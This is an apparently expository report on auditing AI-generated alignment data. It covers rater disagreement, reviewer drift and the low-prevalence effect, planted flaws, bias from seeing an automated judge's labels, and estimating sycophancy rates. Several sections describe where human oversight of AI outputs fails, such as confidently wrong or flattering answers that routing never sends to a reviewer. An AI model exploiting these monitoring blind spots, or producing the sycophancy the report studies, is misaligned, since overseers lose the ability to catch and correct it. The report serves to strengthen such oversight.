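Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and concluded that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally rated safe answers well even if they offered little therapeutic help. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. C stressed that an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and that a model has very little information about a user's circumstances.

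These differences are clearest on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 (92%) a score of 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers and to 96% of the answers that rater A gave a 4. These counts suggest that C applied one strict rule to everything and hardly responded to the qualities that A rewarded. Alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. This is a simpler explanation for the negative alpha than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low.

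The rating scale allowed both rules. A score of 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and, where appropriate, a recommendation to seek professional care. An answer that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep fits neither description. Splitting the criterion into "Does the answer say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help where needed?" would probably have produced much higher agreement. It would not have settled whether an answer must include the disclaimer, which is what A and C disagreed about.

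Averaging doesn't settle the disagreement either. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive answer, a description neither of them had given.

The psychiatrists explained their philosophies after they had finished rating, so some caution about those explanations is sensible. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that experts' stated rules may be an incomplete guide to what they do. Nine experts scored business proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The researchers then adapted a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate when given the expert's stated criteria and a description of their professional background than when given the background alone. The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, but Lin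 and colleagues also suggest that some of the explanations were rationalisations after the fact.

### Clinicians' verdicts on sensitive conversations

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), independent psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to users in serious mental health situations. They faced a simpler question, whether a response was desirable or undesirable, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

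OpenAI calls this reliability fair, but readers can't check that without knowing what share of responses the clinicians considered desirable. Agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if the share was half, but about 0.09 to 0.28 if it was 80%. The responses came from deliberately difficult conversations, so these figures may understate how well clinicians agree on ordinary conversations.

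OpenAI also used these reviews to compare models, and reports that experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A difference that large can be real even if clinicians dispute a quarter of the individual verdicts. The disagreement would be a bigger problem for a developer who wanted to use the verdicts as training labels, because a reliable average doesn't make each verdict reliable.

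### When a crowd matches an expert

On some value-laden questions, an expert adds little. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers judge hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments under political parties' videos. The workers answered whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A domain expert answered the same questions about 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers.

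| Comments | Number | Expert agreed with the crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 88.3% |
| Crowd unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Crowd split | 39 | 71.8% |

The expert contradicted a unanimous crowd on only three comments. With one expert and 81 comments, the true rate of such contradictions could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The expert also agreed more with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) than the workers did with one another (0.47). The expert's average is slightly inflated because hostile comments were more common in the expert's sample, which tends to raise kappa.

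An automated judge did worse than the crowd on the same comments. Qwen3.5, one of the models Hakimi and colleagues tested, agreed with the expert on 75.8% of them. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, the model labeled a comment hostile and the expert did not, sometimes because the comment only argued for stricter immigration policy.

Recognising hostility in a short comment takes fluent German and some knowledge of the country's politics, which many German speakers have. The workers had also passed a qualification test, and each spent about four hours on the task.

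Crowdworkers did much worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text treats climate change as a security threat. Thirteen language models and 165 crowdworkers then applied the same written instructions to some of the same texts. Agreement with the researchers, measured by alpha, averaged 0.199 for the crowdworkers and 0.329 for the models, and the models were closer to the researchers in 11 of the 14 tasks.

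For two tasks, Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five subject specialists with doctorates. Each specialist classified 20 texts from one task. Half were the texts the models had agreed on most, and half were those they had agreed on least.

| Who is compared | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialist and research coder | 90.0% | 55.5% |
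| Specialist and language model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Specialist and crowdworker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

On contested texts, the specialists agreed with one another only slightly more often than if they had answered at random, so their subject knowledge did not make the borderline cases clear. Each column covers only 20 texts, so small differences within a column mean nothing, but the fall from 93% to 60% is large.

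On the clear texts, specialists nearly always agreed, and so did the research coders, who were not specialists in these topics, but the crowdworkers often gave a different answer. A lack of subject knowledge can't be the main reason, or the research coders would have struggled too. The crowdworkers more likely lacked practice or care, since each saw an unfamiliar set of instructions once and applied it to 20 texts. Workers who knew more about politics or had more education did not do clearly better once the researchers accounted for which task they had.

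This may also explain why crowdworkers performed so differently in the two studies. Hakimi and colleagues screened their workers and asked them two plain questions about comments typically about 14 words long. A developer who finds that crowdworkers do badly should try better training and simpler questions before paying for specialists.

### Knowing the rules

Clearer written rules can improve agreement even when coders' subject knowledge stays the same. In one task, the research coders reached an alpha of only about 0.27 when deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance for mixed cases. When the same coders classified the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

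That result is somewhat inflated, because the coders had written the new rules and already knew the texts. In a fairer test, ten crowdworkers used the old instructions and twelve others used the new ones on the same 20 texts. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old instructions and 0.36 with the new ones, but their agreement with the research coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. So the new rules made the workers more consistent with one another but did not clearly bring them closer to the researchers' reading.

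Similarly, Hakimi and colleagues got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175 in an early pilot with one overall question about hostility, and an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49 with the two separate questions. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a comment was derogatory, not whether it was about immigrants.

Laypeople who study a value specification should get better at catching answers that break an explicit rule, but they will still have to use their own judgment on passages that call for tact.

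### Errors of knowledge and disputes over values

Experts are worth their cost when an answer could be wrong in a way only they would recognise. The lithium answer is one example. Another is vagueness in research answers, which three language researchers rejected far more often than reward models did. A layperson can't reliably tell which answers need an expert, because nothing in "a short course of ibuprofen is fine for most people" looks wrong. The developer should therefore send answers to experts by topic, for example all sampled answers about medication, rather than wait for other reviewers to flag a problem.

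The pharmacist can point out the danger, but pharmacology can't settle how the model should respond to it. One corrected answer explains the risk of taking ibuprofen, suggests asking about paracetamol and leaves the decision to the user. Another firmly tells her not to take ibuprofen and gives no further advice until she has called her doctor. Two pharmacists could agree on every fact and still prefer different answers, because one gives more weight to her autonomy and the other to her safety. Their knowledge of how often patients ignore warnings is relevant, but the developer has to decide how much risk the model should leave to the user and write that decision into the specification.

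Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical philosophy before they start, and keeping each expert's ratings separate instead of averaging them. A developer could then see whether an expert gave a low score because the advice seemed dangerous or because the answer didn't say that it came from an AI. The developer could also see how much the scores depend on which experts were hired. Three psychiatrists with C's standard for disclaimers would have agreed almost perfectly and given about nine answers in ten a 2, while three with A's standard would have given nearly all the same answers a 3 or higher.

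## How reviewers' judgements change over long sessions and campaigns

Experts may apply a settled standard for disclaimers differently in their tenth hour of review than in their first. One person would need about six months of full-time work to read all 20,000 dialogues in the hypothetical batch.

Fatigue is a loss of care during a session, and rest should cure it. Drift is a gradual change in a reviewer's standard over weeks, such as coming to see "your instinct is spot on" as ordinary politeness, and a night's sleep won't reverse it. When flaws are rare, even a fresh reviewer on her first day can miss them, because after ninety sound answers in a row she expects the next to be sound too. All three can look the same in an audit's records, because in each case the reviewer flags fewer answers.

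### Fatigue and practice in one sitting

A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that measures fatigue in audits of generated alignment data, though older or less visible work may exist. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides loosely related evidence from a survey of its seven annotators, who judged stories. Four reported no fatigue, one said that fatigue would have changed their annotations, and two said "maybe". This evidence is weak because tired people may not know what they missed.

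Practice counteracts fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. The paper's own data, from 44 students who labelled tweets, can't show when the improvement stops, because the analysis left out the later tweets to avoid the effects of fatigue. A reviewer might well improve for an hour and then get worse, and comparing the first and last verdicts of the day could then show no change.

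### Falling agreement in a Setswana campaign

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded a decline over several weeks. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500. They chose when to work and could not see one another's labels.

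Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so with five labels, raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which does not show the decline and counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers used.

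The students may have become tired or bored. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the students, and Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But a change in how often the students used each label could also explain an increase this small. If the tweets came in random order, a careful student who used the labels in their final proportions (15% positive, 42% negative, 43% neutral) would produce runs averaging 1.6. An equally careful student who had come to label 60% of tweets neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive would average 1.8.

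That would mean the student's line between negative and neutral had drifted. Most of the disagreements were also over these two labels. Pairs of students split between them 1,448 times, compared with 420 times between positive and neutral. The paper contradicts itself on whether this confusion grew. The results section reports that it intensified in later batches, while the discussion describes it as stable and points instead to a rise in disagreement across all labels. Growing disagreement over one boundary would suggest drift, and a general rise would suggest carelessness.

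The students' speed did not predict how often they agreed. They went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. A developer who monitors only reviewers' speed could therefore miss a similar decline in agreement.

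The time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet was a much better predictor.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in shared online sessions. The gaps between annotators grew as the campaign went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the seventh. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. Long gaps may have lowered agreement, or busy students may have both postponed the work and done it less carefully.

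The 901 tweets in the top row are also suspicious. Three people who choose their own hours should seldom reach the same tweet within a minute of one another. If they had just happened to work on the same afternoons, gaps of several minutes should be common, but these students had only 120 gaps of between a minute and an hour. Most likely they sat together and labelled the tweets at the same pace. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. If they discussed the tweets, the kappa of 0.98 isn't evidence that they reached the same answers independently.

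Without those 901 tweets, kappa for the campaign would be about 0.68. If most of them were in the early batches, as the average gaps suggest, part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 came from the students starting to work separately. The researchers have released the timestamps, so someone could help test this by comparing short and long gaps within one batch. Until then, an auditor should be wary of the advice to label together, because a second reviewer who has talked to the first adds little new evidence.

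The study also does not show that the students became less accurate, since the tweets had no independent answer key. Judging the sentiment of a tweet in nine seconds requires much less reading than an audit task such as deciding whether a long answer flatters the user.

### Crowdworkers who stayed accurate for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no decline in a much larger sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. They analysed 5.4 million image descriptions by 2,674 workers over nine months, 0.8 million question-and-answer pairs about images by 2,179 workers over three months, and about 2.5 million checks of such pairs by 3,913 workers over three months. To measure accuracy over time, they looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several items.

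| Work | Long-term workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

"Accurate" here means that a majority of workers agreed, so all the workers' standards could have shifted together without affecting the figures. Hata and colleagues partly tested for this by sending 15,000 descriptions and question-and-answer pairs to new workers six months later. The new majority gave the same verdict on 99.3% of them, which makes a large shared shift unlikely on this task.

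They also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to test whether people do only as much as they must. Some had to get 70% of the hidden test questions right to have their work accepted, and others 96%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all groups, but the groups differed in who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their own score, 200 stopped once it dropped below the limit. Some of the stability therefore probably comes from people leaving when they did badly or got tired, which reviewers on a contract with a quota can't do so easily.

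There are other reasons not to expect the same stability in an audit. The study compared the start and end of each worker's total time on the task, so a dip late in every session would have averaged out. The checks took only 3.4 to 4.5 seconds each, and anyone can see from a picture whether "the zebras have stripes" is true. A reviewer of a three-minute dialogue has to remember the founder's figures, follow the argument and decide whether a compliment is deserved, with no picture to check against. Accuracy can also stay high when a reviewer stops catching flaws. If 5% of the answers in a batch are flawed, a reviewer who passes them all without reading is still 95% accurate.

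More worryingly for an audit, the workers' writing became more formulaic. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions relied heavily on phrases that were factually correct but would fit almost any image. A reviewer could fall into a similar routine, looking for the sum about the rent, passing every answer that contains it and no longer noticing the compliment at the end. Hata and colleagues limit their conclusions to short labelling tasks.

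### A shift that all reviewers share

Drift in reviewers' judgements does the most damage when it consistently favours one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who judge answers for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may come to prefer immediate, unconditional validation over answers that move on to advice. If so, strained reviewers would become more tolerant of the sycophancy that an audit should catch. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not measure the effect. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain that it cites comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing models' answers.

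Adding reviewers doesn't correct a shift that they all share, whatever caused it. Suppose ten reviewers each estimate the flaw rate of the same batch, and each is typically off by four percentage points in a random direction. Their average will typically be off by about 1.3 points, and with 100 reviewers by 0.4, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If all of them have also become more tolerant of flattery and report a rate three points lower as a result, this lowers the average by three points however many reviewers there are. Measuring agreement between them won't reveal the shift because they have all moved together.

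Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the shift in preference data as fδ, where f is the fraction of labels from people in the altered state and δ is how much that state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference for the validating answer becomes 53%. Shared working conditions can also correlate raters' other errors. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the three-point shift. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among such raters.

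The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. The others concern the models trained on such preferences:

- They should validate users most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all on factual questions.
- Models trained with different rater populations and conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
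- In answers to distressed users, affected models should offer more validation for each piece of practical redirection.
- When a user hints at suicidal thoughts, they should lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters themselves. Outsiders can't test it without companies' records of who judged what and when, but a developer auditing its own data has those records. If reviewers' verdicts stay stable over time after the developer accounts for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, the hypothesis becomes less likely. A company could also produce the patterns in the models by deliberately designing a warm assistant. The proposed pilot, on three training stages of the open model Tulu 3, would test whether the measures of emotional style work, not whether strain caused the patterns.

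### Flaws too rare to expect

There is far more evidence that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, though most of it comes from image searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not solve the problem when Wolfe's group tried it.

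*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications and finds that when targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

A reviewer checking answers for sycophancy may flag fewer of them over time because she has become more reluctant to flag, even if she can still distinguish flattery from honesty as well as before. Suppose she flags any answer that seems sycophantic enough to pass some threshold. She starts with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, like the single reader estimated from Rehani and colleagues' questionnaire. If her threshold rises by half a standard deviation of her impressions, sensitivity falls to 61%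 and false alarms to 10%. In a batch where 5% of answers are sycophantic, she would flag about a quarter of all answers at first and an eighth later. A developer might wrongly conclude that the generating model had improved. Correcting the later count with her original error rates would give an impossible flaw rate below zero.

However, the threshold can also move the other way when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger rise in reluctance when people learned after each item whether they had been right, because that feedback keeps confirming how rare targets are. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous items without feedback, they widen a category as examples of it become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) found this with images and with written research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to judge innocuous ones unethical. Judging proposals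 is closer to an audit than looking for a letter on a screen is. A reviewer who hardly ever sees gross flattery, and is never told whether her verdicts are right, might start to flag ordinary courtesy.

Reviewers' beliefs about the flaw rate may matter as much as feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In the main part, the students got no feedback but knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse, because voting magnifies the more common verdict, which was the wrong one for cancerous cells.

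Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 workers on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, but the workers also saw other images with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. Workers in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms. Telling reviewers "we expect about 1% of these to be bad" might have a similar effect on their judgements.

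Other causes of misses may apply to reading to different degrees. One explanation given in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is that people who repeatedly press "absent" can get into the habit of pressing it too quickly. That seems less likely when each verdict follows three minutes of reading. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. Wandering attention could be at least as serious in an audit, since a reader's eyes can move down a page while she thinks about something else. Boredom can also cause it in readers who aren't tired.

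If 1% of examples are flawed, a reviewer who reads 20 dialogues an hour meets one flaw every five hours on average. It is uncertain whether the miss rates from the image experiments apply here, but the table shows how much they would raise the earlier figure of 299 examples if they did.

| Share of flaws missed | Chance of flagging at least one flaw in 299 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
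|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 299 |
| 7% | 94% | 321 |
| 30% | 88% | 427 |
| 51.1% | 77% | 612 |

The miss rate for mild flattery could be higher than any of these, since it is hard to recognise even when it is common. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers' sensitivity on a test where half the answers are flawed will hold when only 1% are.

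## Changes to the review procedure, with a worked audit

Reviewers may catch fewer flaws in a real batch than in a test, so a developer has to measure their sensitivity during the audit. The auditor can do this by adding known defects, called planted flaws, to the review queue. Other changes aim to help reviewers notice more, or to keep an automated judge from swaying them. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking and labelling tasks, so applying it to value-laden dialogues takes some guesswork.

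### Planted flaws and the removal of weak reviewers

Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022), in *QAMPARI*, had crowdworkers check a dataset of questions with many correct answers, planted wrong answers in 10% of the cases, and rejected workers who failed to spot them. The workers had to say whether Wikipedia supported each answer. Nearly all the answers were right, so without the planted errors a worker could have approved everything without reading it. Twenty-four people checked 30,259 answers at an average of $12.50 an hour. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, similarly made expert-labelled questions 10% of a checking task, and dismissed seven workers who got fewer than half of them right.

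Neither team tested whether planting improved the data. Nangia and colleagues ran a randomised trial of selection, but on people who wrote reading questions, with the aim of getting questions that people could answer and models could not. When experts graded the writers, sent feedback and kept the best, people beat one model by 13.9 percentage points on questions that all annotators answered alike. The margin was 9.7 points when other crowdworkers did most of the grading, and 7.0 with no selection. This favours letting experts decide who stays, though the grading took about 30 minutes of expert time per writer.

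When an auditor removes reviewers based on a handful of planted flaws, the result depends partly on luck. If the rule is to drop anyone who catches fewer than half of ten, a reviewer whose true sensitivity is 50% has a 38% chance of being dropped. The auditor shouldn't then use the same ten flaws to measure the remaining team, because reviewers who were lucky on them are more likely to have stayed. The auditor also needs to check for false alarms.

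A bigger danger is planting flaws that are too easy to catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures themselves and put deliberate errors in some of them. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, and 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the task's written rules.

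Suppose a developer plants only the easiest errors, finds that reviewers catch 82% of them, and uses that rate to set the sample size. Under the earlier acceptance plan, with a limit of three detected flaws, 162 examples would seem to be enough. But if reviewers catch only 31% of the real flaws, a batch with a 5% flaw rate passes 76% of the time instead of 10%. In a review for sycophancy, gross praise is probably about as easy to catch as a spelling error, while a compliment inside a critical answer is closer in difficulty to a rule error.

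### Judging before the automated label appears

Showing reviewers the automated judge's label and asking them to correct it can shift their answers towards that label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic with any of 20 themes, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

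| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions in view |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident. GPT-4's F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match with the human labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels changed, while GPT-4's stayed the same. An auditor who shows reviewers a judge's labels before they choose their own will mostly find that the judge is right.

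The themes have no answer key, so some of the movement could have been improvement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks with known answers, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three raters. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons. When Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, raters' accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

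Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini, because raters did better where the model was right. But they caught fewer of the model's mistakes, which a developer who looked only at the totals would have missed. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the difference. They hid which candidate Sonnet preferred, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep raters independent.

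Reviewers' accuracy depends on what they see as well as when they see it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people checked factual sentences while seeing different parts of an AI assistant's output. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict together did worse than unaided people, but those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did not (64.0% correct, compared with 61.5% unaided). When the assistant was right, the group that saw only search results and evidence did better than unaided people (79.3% compared with 71.3%). In a later round with more practised raters, however, the evidence no longer helped, and the display that included the verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

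An audit for flattery has no obvious equivalent of search results, since the relevant facts are usually in the user's own message. The simplest procedure is to hide the label, the source and the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict. She may then see the judge's verdict and revise hers, but the auditor keeps both of her verdicts and uses the first for all estimates. This requires little beyond a change to the review software.

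*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues for the same order, on the grounds that people under time pressure tend to approve a machine's proposal. There is good reason to hide the label at first, but less support for revealing it afterwards. Shi and colleagues propose asking for a human judgement first but did not test it, while Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance.

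It is also unclear whether experts resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), the annotator who knew the subject best scored 72.9% without an AI tool and 60.0% or 66.7% with one. Another annotator, who knew AI tools well, more than doubled a poor score with one. The study had only three annotators, so this is very weak evidence.

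### A question for each named flaw

A direct form replaces the general verdict with a separate question about each flaw:

- Does the answer praise the user for something that the message gives no evidence of?
- What is the most specific claim in the answer that the user could check or act on?
- If the answer says that it depends, does it say on what?

This change rests mostly on judgement, because the evidence that people recognise flattery when asked about it comes from cases of strong flattery. It will probably add about a minute per dialogue and some false alarms, because a reviewer looking for praise will also flag deserved praise.

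The evidence is better on how much work a flag should involve. Beck and colleagues randomly required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. Those participants flagged fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a plain comparison (68% compared with 66%) but did not differ after adjustment for other factors. However, an audit exists to catch flaws, and requiring a written reason for a flag but not for a pass will probably lower sensitivity. The second question above avoids this by asking for a quotation for both. Beck and colleagues also offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, which made no meaningful difference.

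### Reading the same answer twice

An auditor can also put some dialogues into the queue twice, far apart, and see whether the reviewer gives the same verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analysed this check for people who choose the better of two answers, where differing tastes make it hard to call any choice wrong. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator sometimes contradicts herself, with probability δ/2. The chance that two verdicts on the same pair match is then

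P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who always pays attention gives the same answer on 95% of repeated pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so on 86%. An expert could inspect the annotator's choices instead. On three of four real preference datasets, the calculations show that the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell careful work from partly careless work. Checking repeats often takes fewer pairs and doesn't require an expert.

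Those results don't carry over well to an audit for rare flaws. In the model, careless reviewers guess at random, but a bored reviewer in an audit is more likely to pass everything, and then all her repeats match. An attentive reviewer who never notices mild flattery will also have matching repeats. A small number of repeats also gives an imprecise estimate, since 18 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%. Repeats are more useful for detecting drift, if the auditor takes borderline dialogues from the first week and shows them again in the sixth. Each repeat takes as long to review as a new dialogue, and planted flaws are usually a better use of that time.

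### Critiques written by a model

A model can list an answer's possible faults for the reviewer to confirm or dismiss, but when flaws are rare, most of its critiques may be false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly criticises 20% of sound ones. Among 200 dialogues with 10 sycophantic answers, it will write 9 justified critiques and 38 unjustified ones. The reviewer then has to dismiss about four critiques in five, each of which may be fluent and plausible. At a minute each, dismissing the 38 takes about 40 minutes. The risk to her judgement is worse, because she may start to believe the unjustified critiques or stop reading them.

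*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues summarise results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also mention that a critic that reports more of the real problems tends to invent more problems too.

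If a developer uses critiques at all, it is safest to show them after the reviewer has given a verdict. Each critique should quote the suspect sentence and give no overall grade. This advice is a judgement, made by analogy with the fact-checking results. The developer should also measure the critic's false-alarm rate on its own data before reviewers see any critiques.

### Letting an automated judge direct the reading

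People may do better than the judge when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they saw the evidence. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

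Shi and colleagues had less success across 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even when they used the test results to choose the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. They note that routing by confidence may never send a confidently wrong answer to a person. A judge model that has learned to favor flattery would probably score flattering answers highly and with confidence, so a person might never review them.

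For an audit, a judge is more useful for finding examples than for deciding about them. In the batch of 20,000 dialogues, 1,000 are sycophantic. A judge that catches 70% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones will flag 700 sycophantic answers and 950 sound ones. A reviewer who reads 100 of these flagged dialogues will find about 42 sycophantic answers, compared with about 5 in 100 random dialogues. The reviewer can learn from those 42 what the generator does wrong, but not how common the flaw is. The judge also misses 300 sycophantic answers, which remain among the 18,350 dialogues it passed.

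### Correcting the judge with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on the whole batch with human verdicts on a random part of it. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, then

estimated flaw rate = judge's flag rate in the batch + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample.

The judge above flags 8.25% of the batch. In a typical random sample of 400, it misses 6 of the 20 sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 19 sound ones. The average difference between the human and judge verdicts is therefore (6 − 19)/400, or −3.25%, and the corrected estimate is 8.25% − 3.25% = 5%. The judge's errors no longer bias the estimate, provided that the sample is random and the human verdicts are right.

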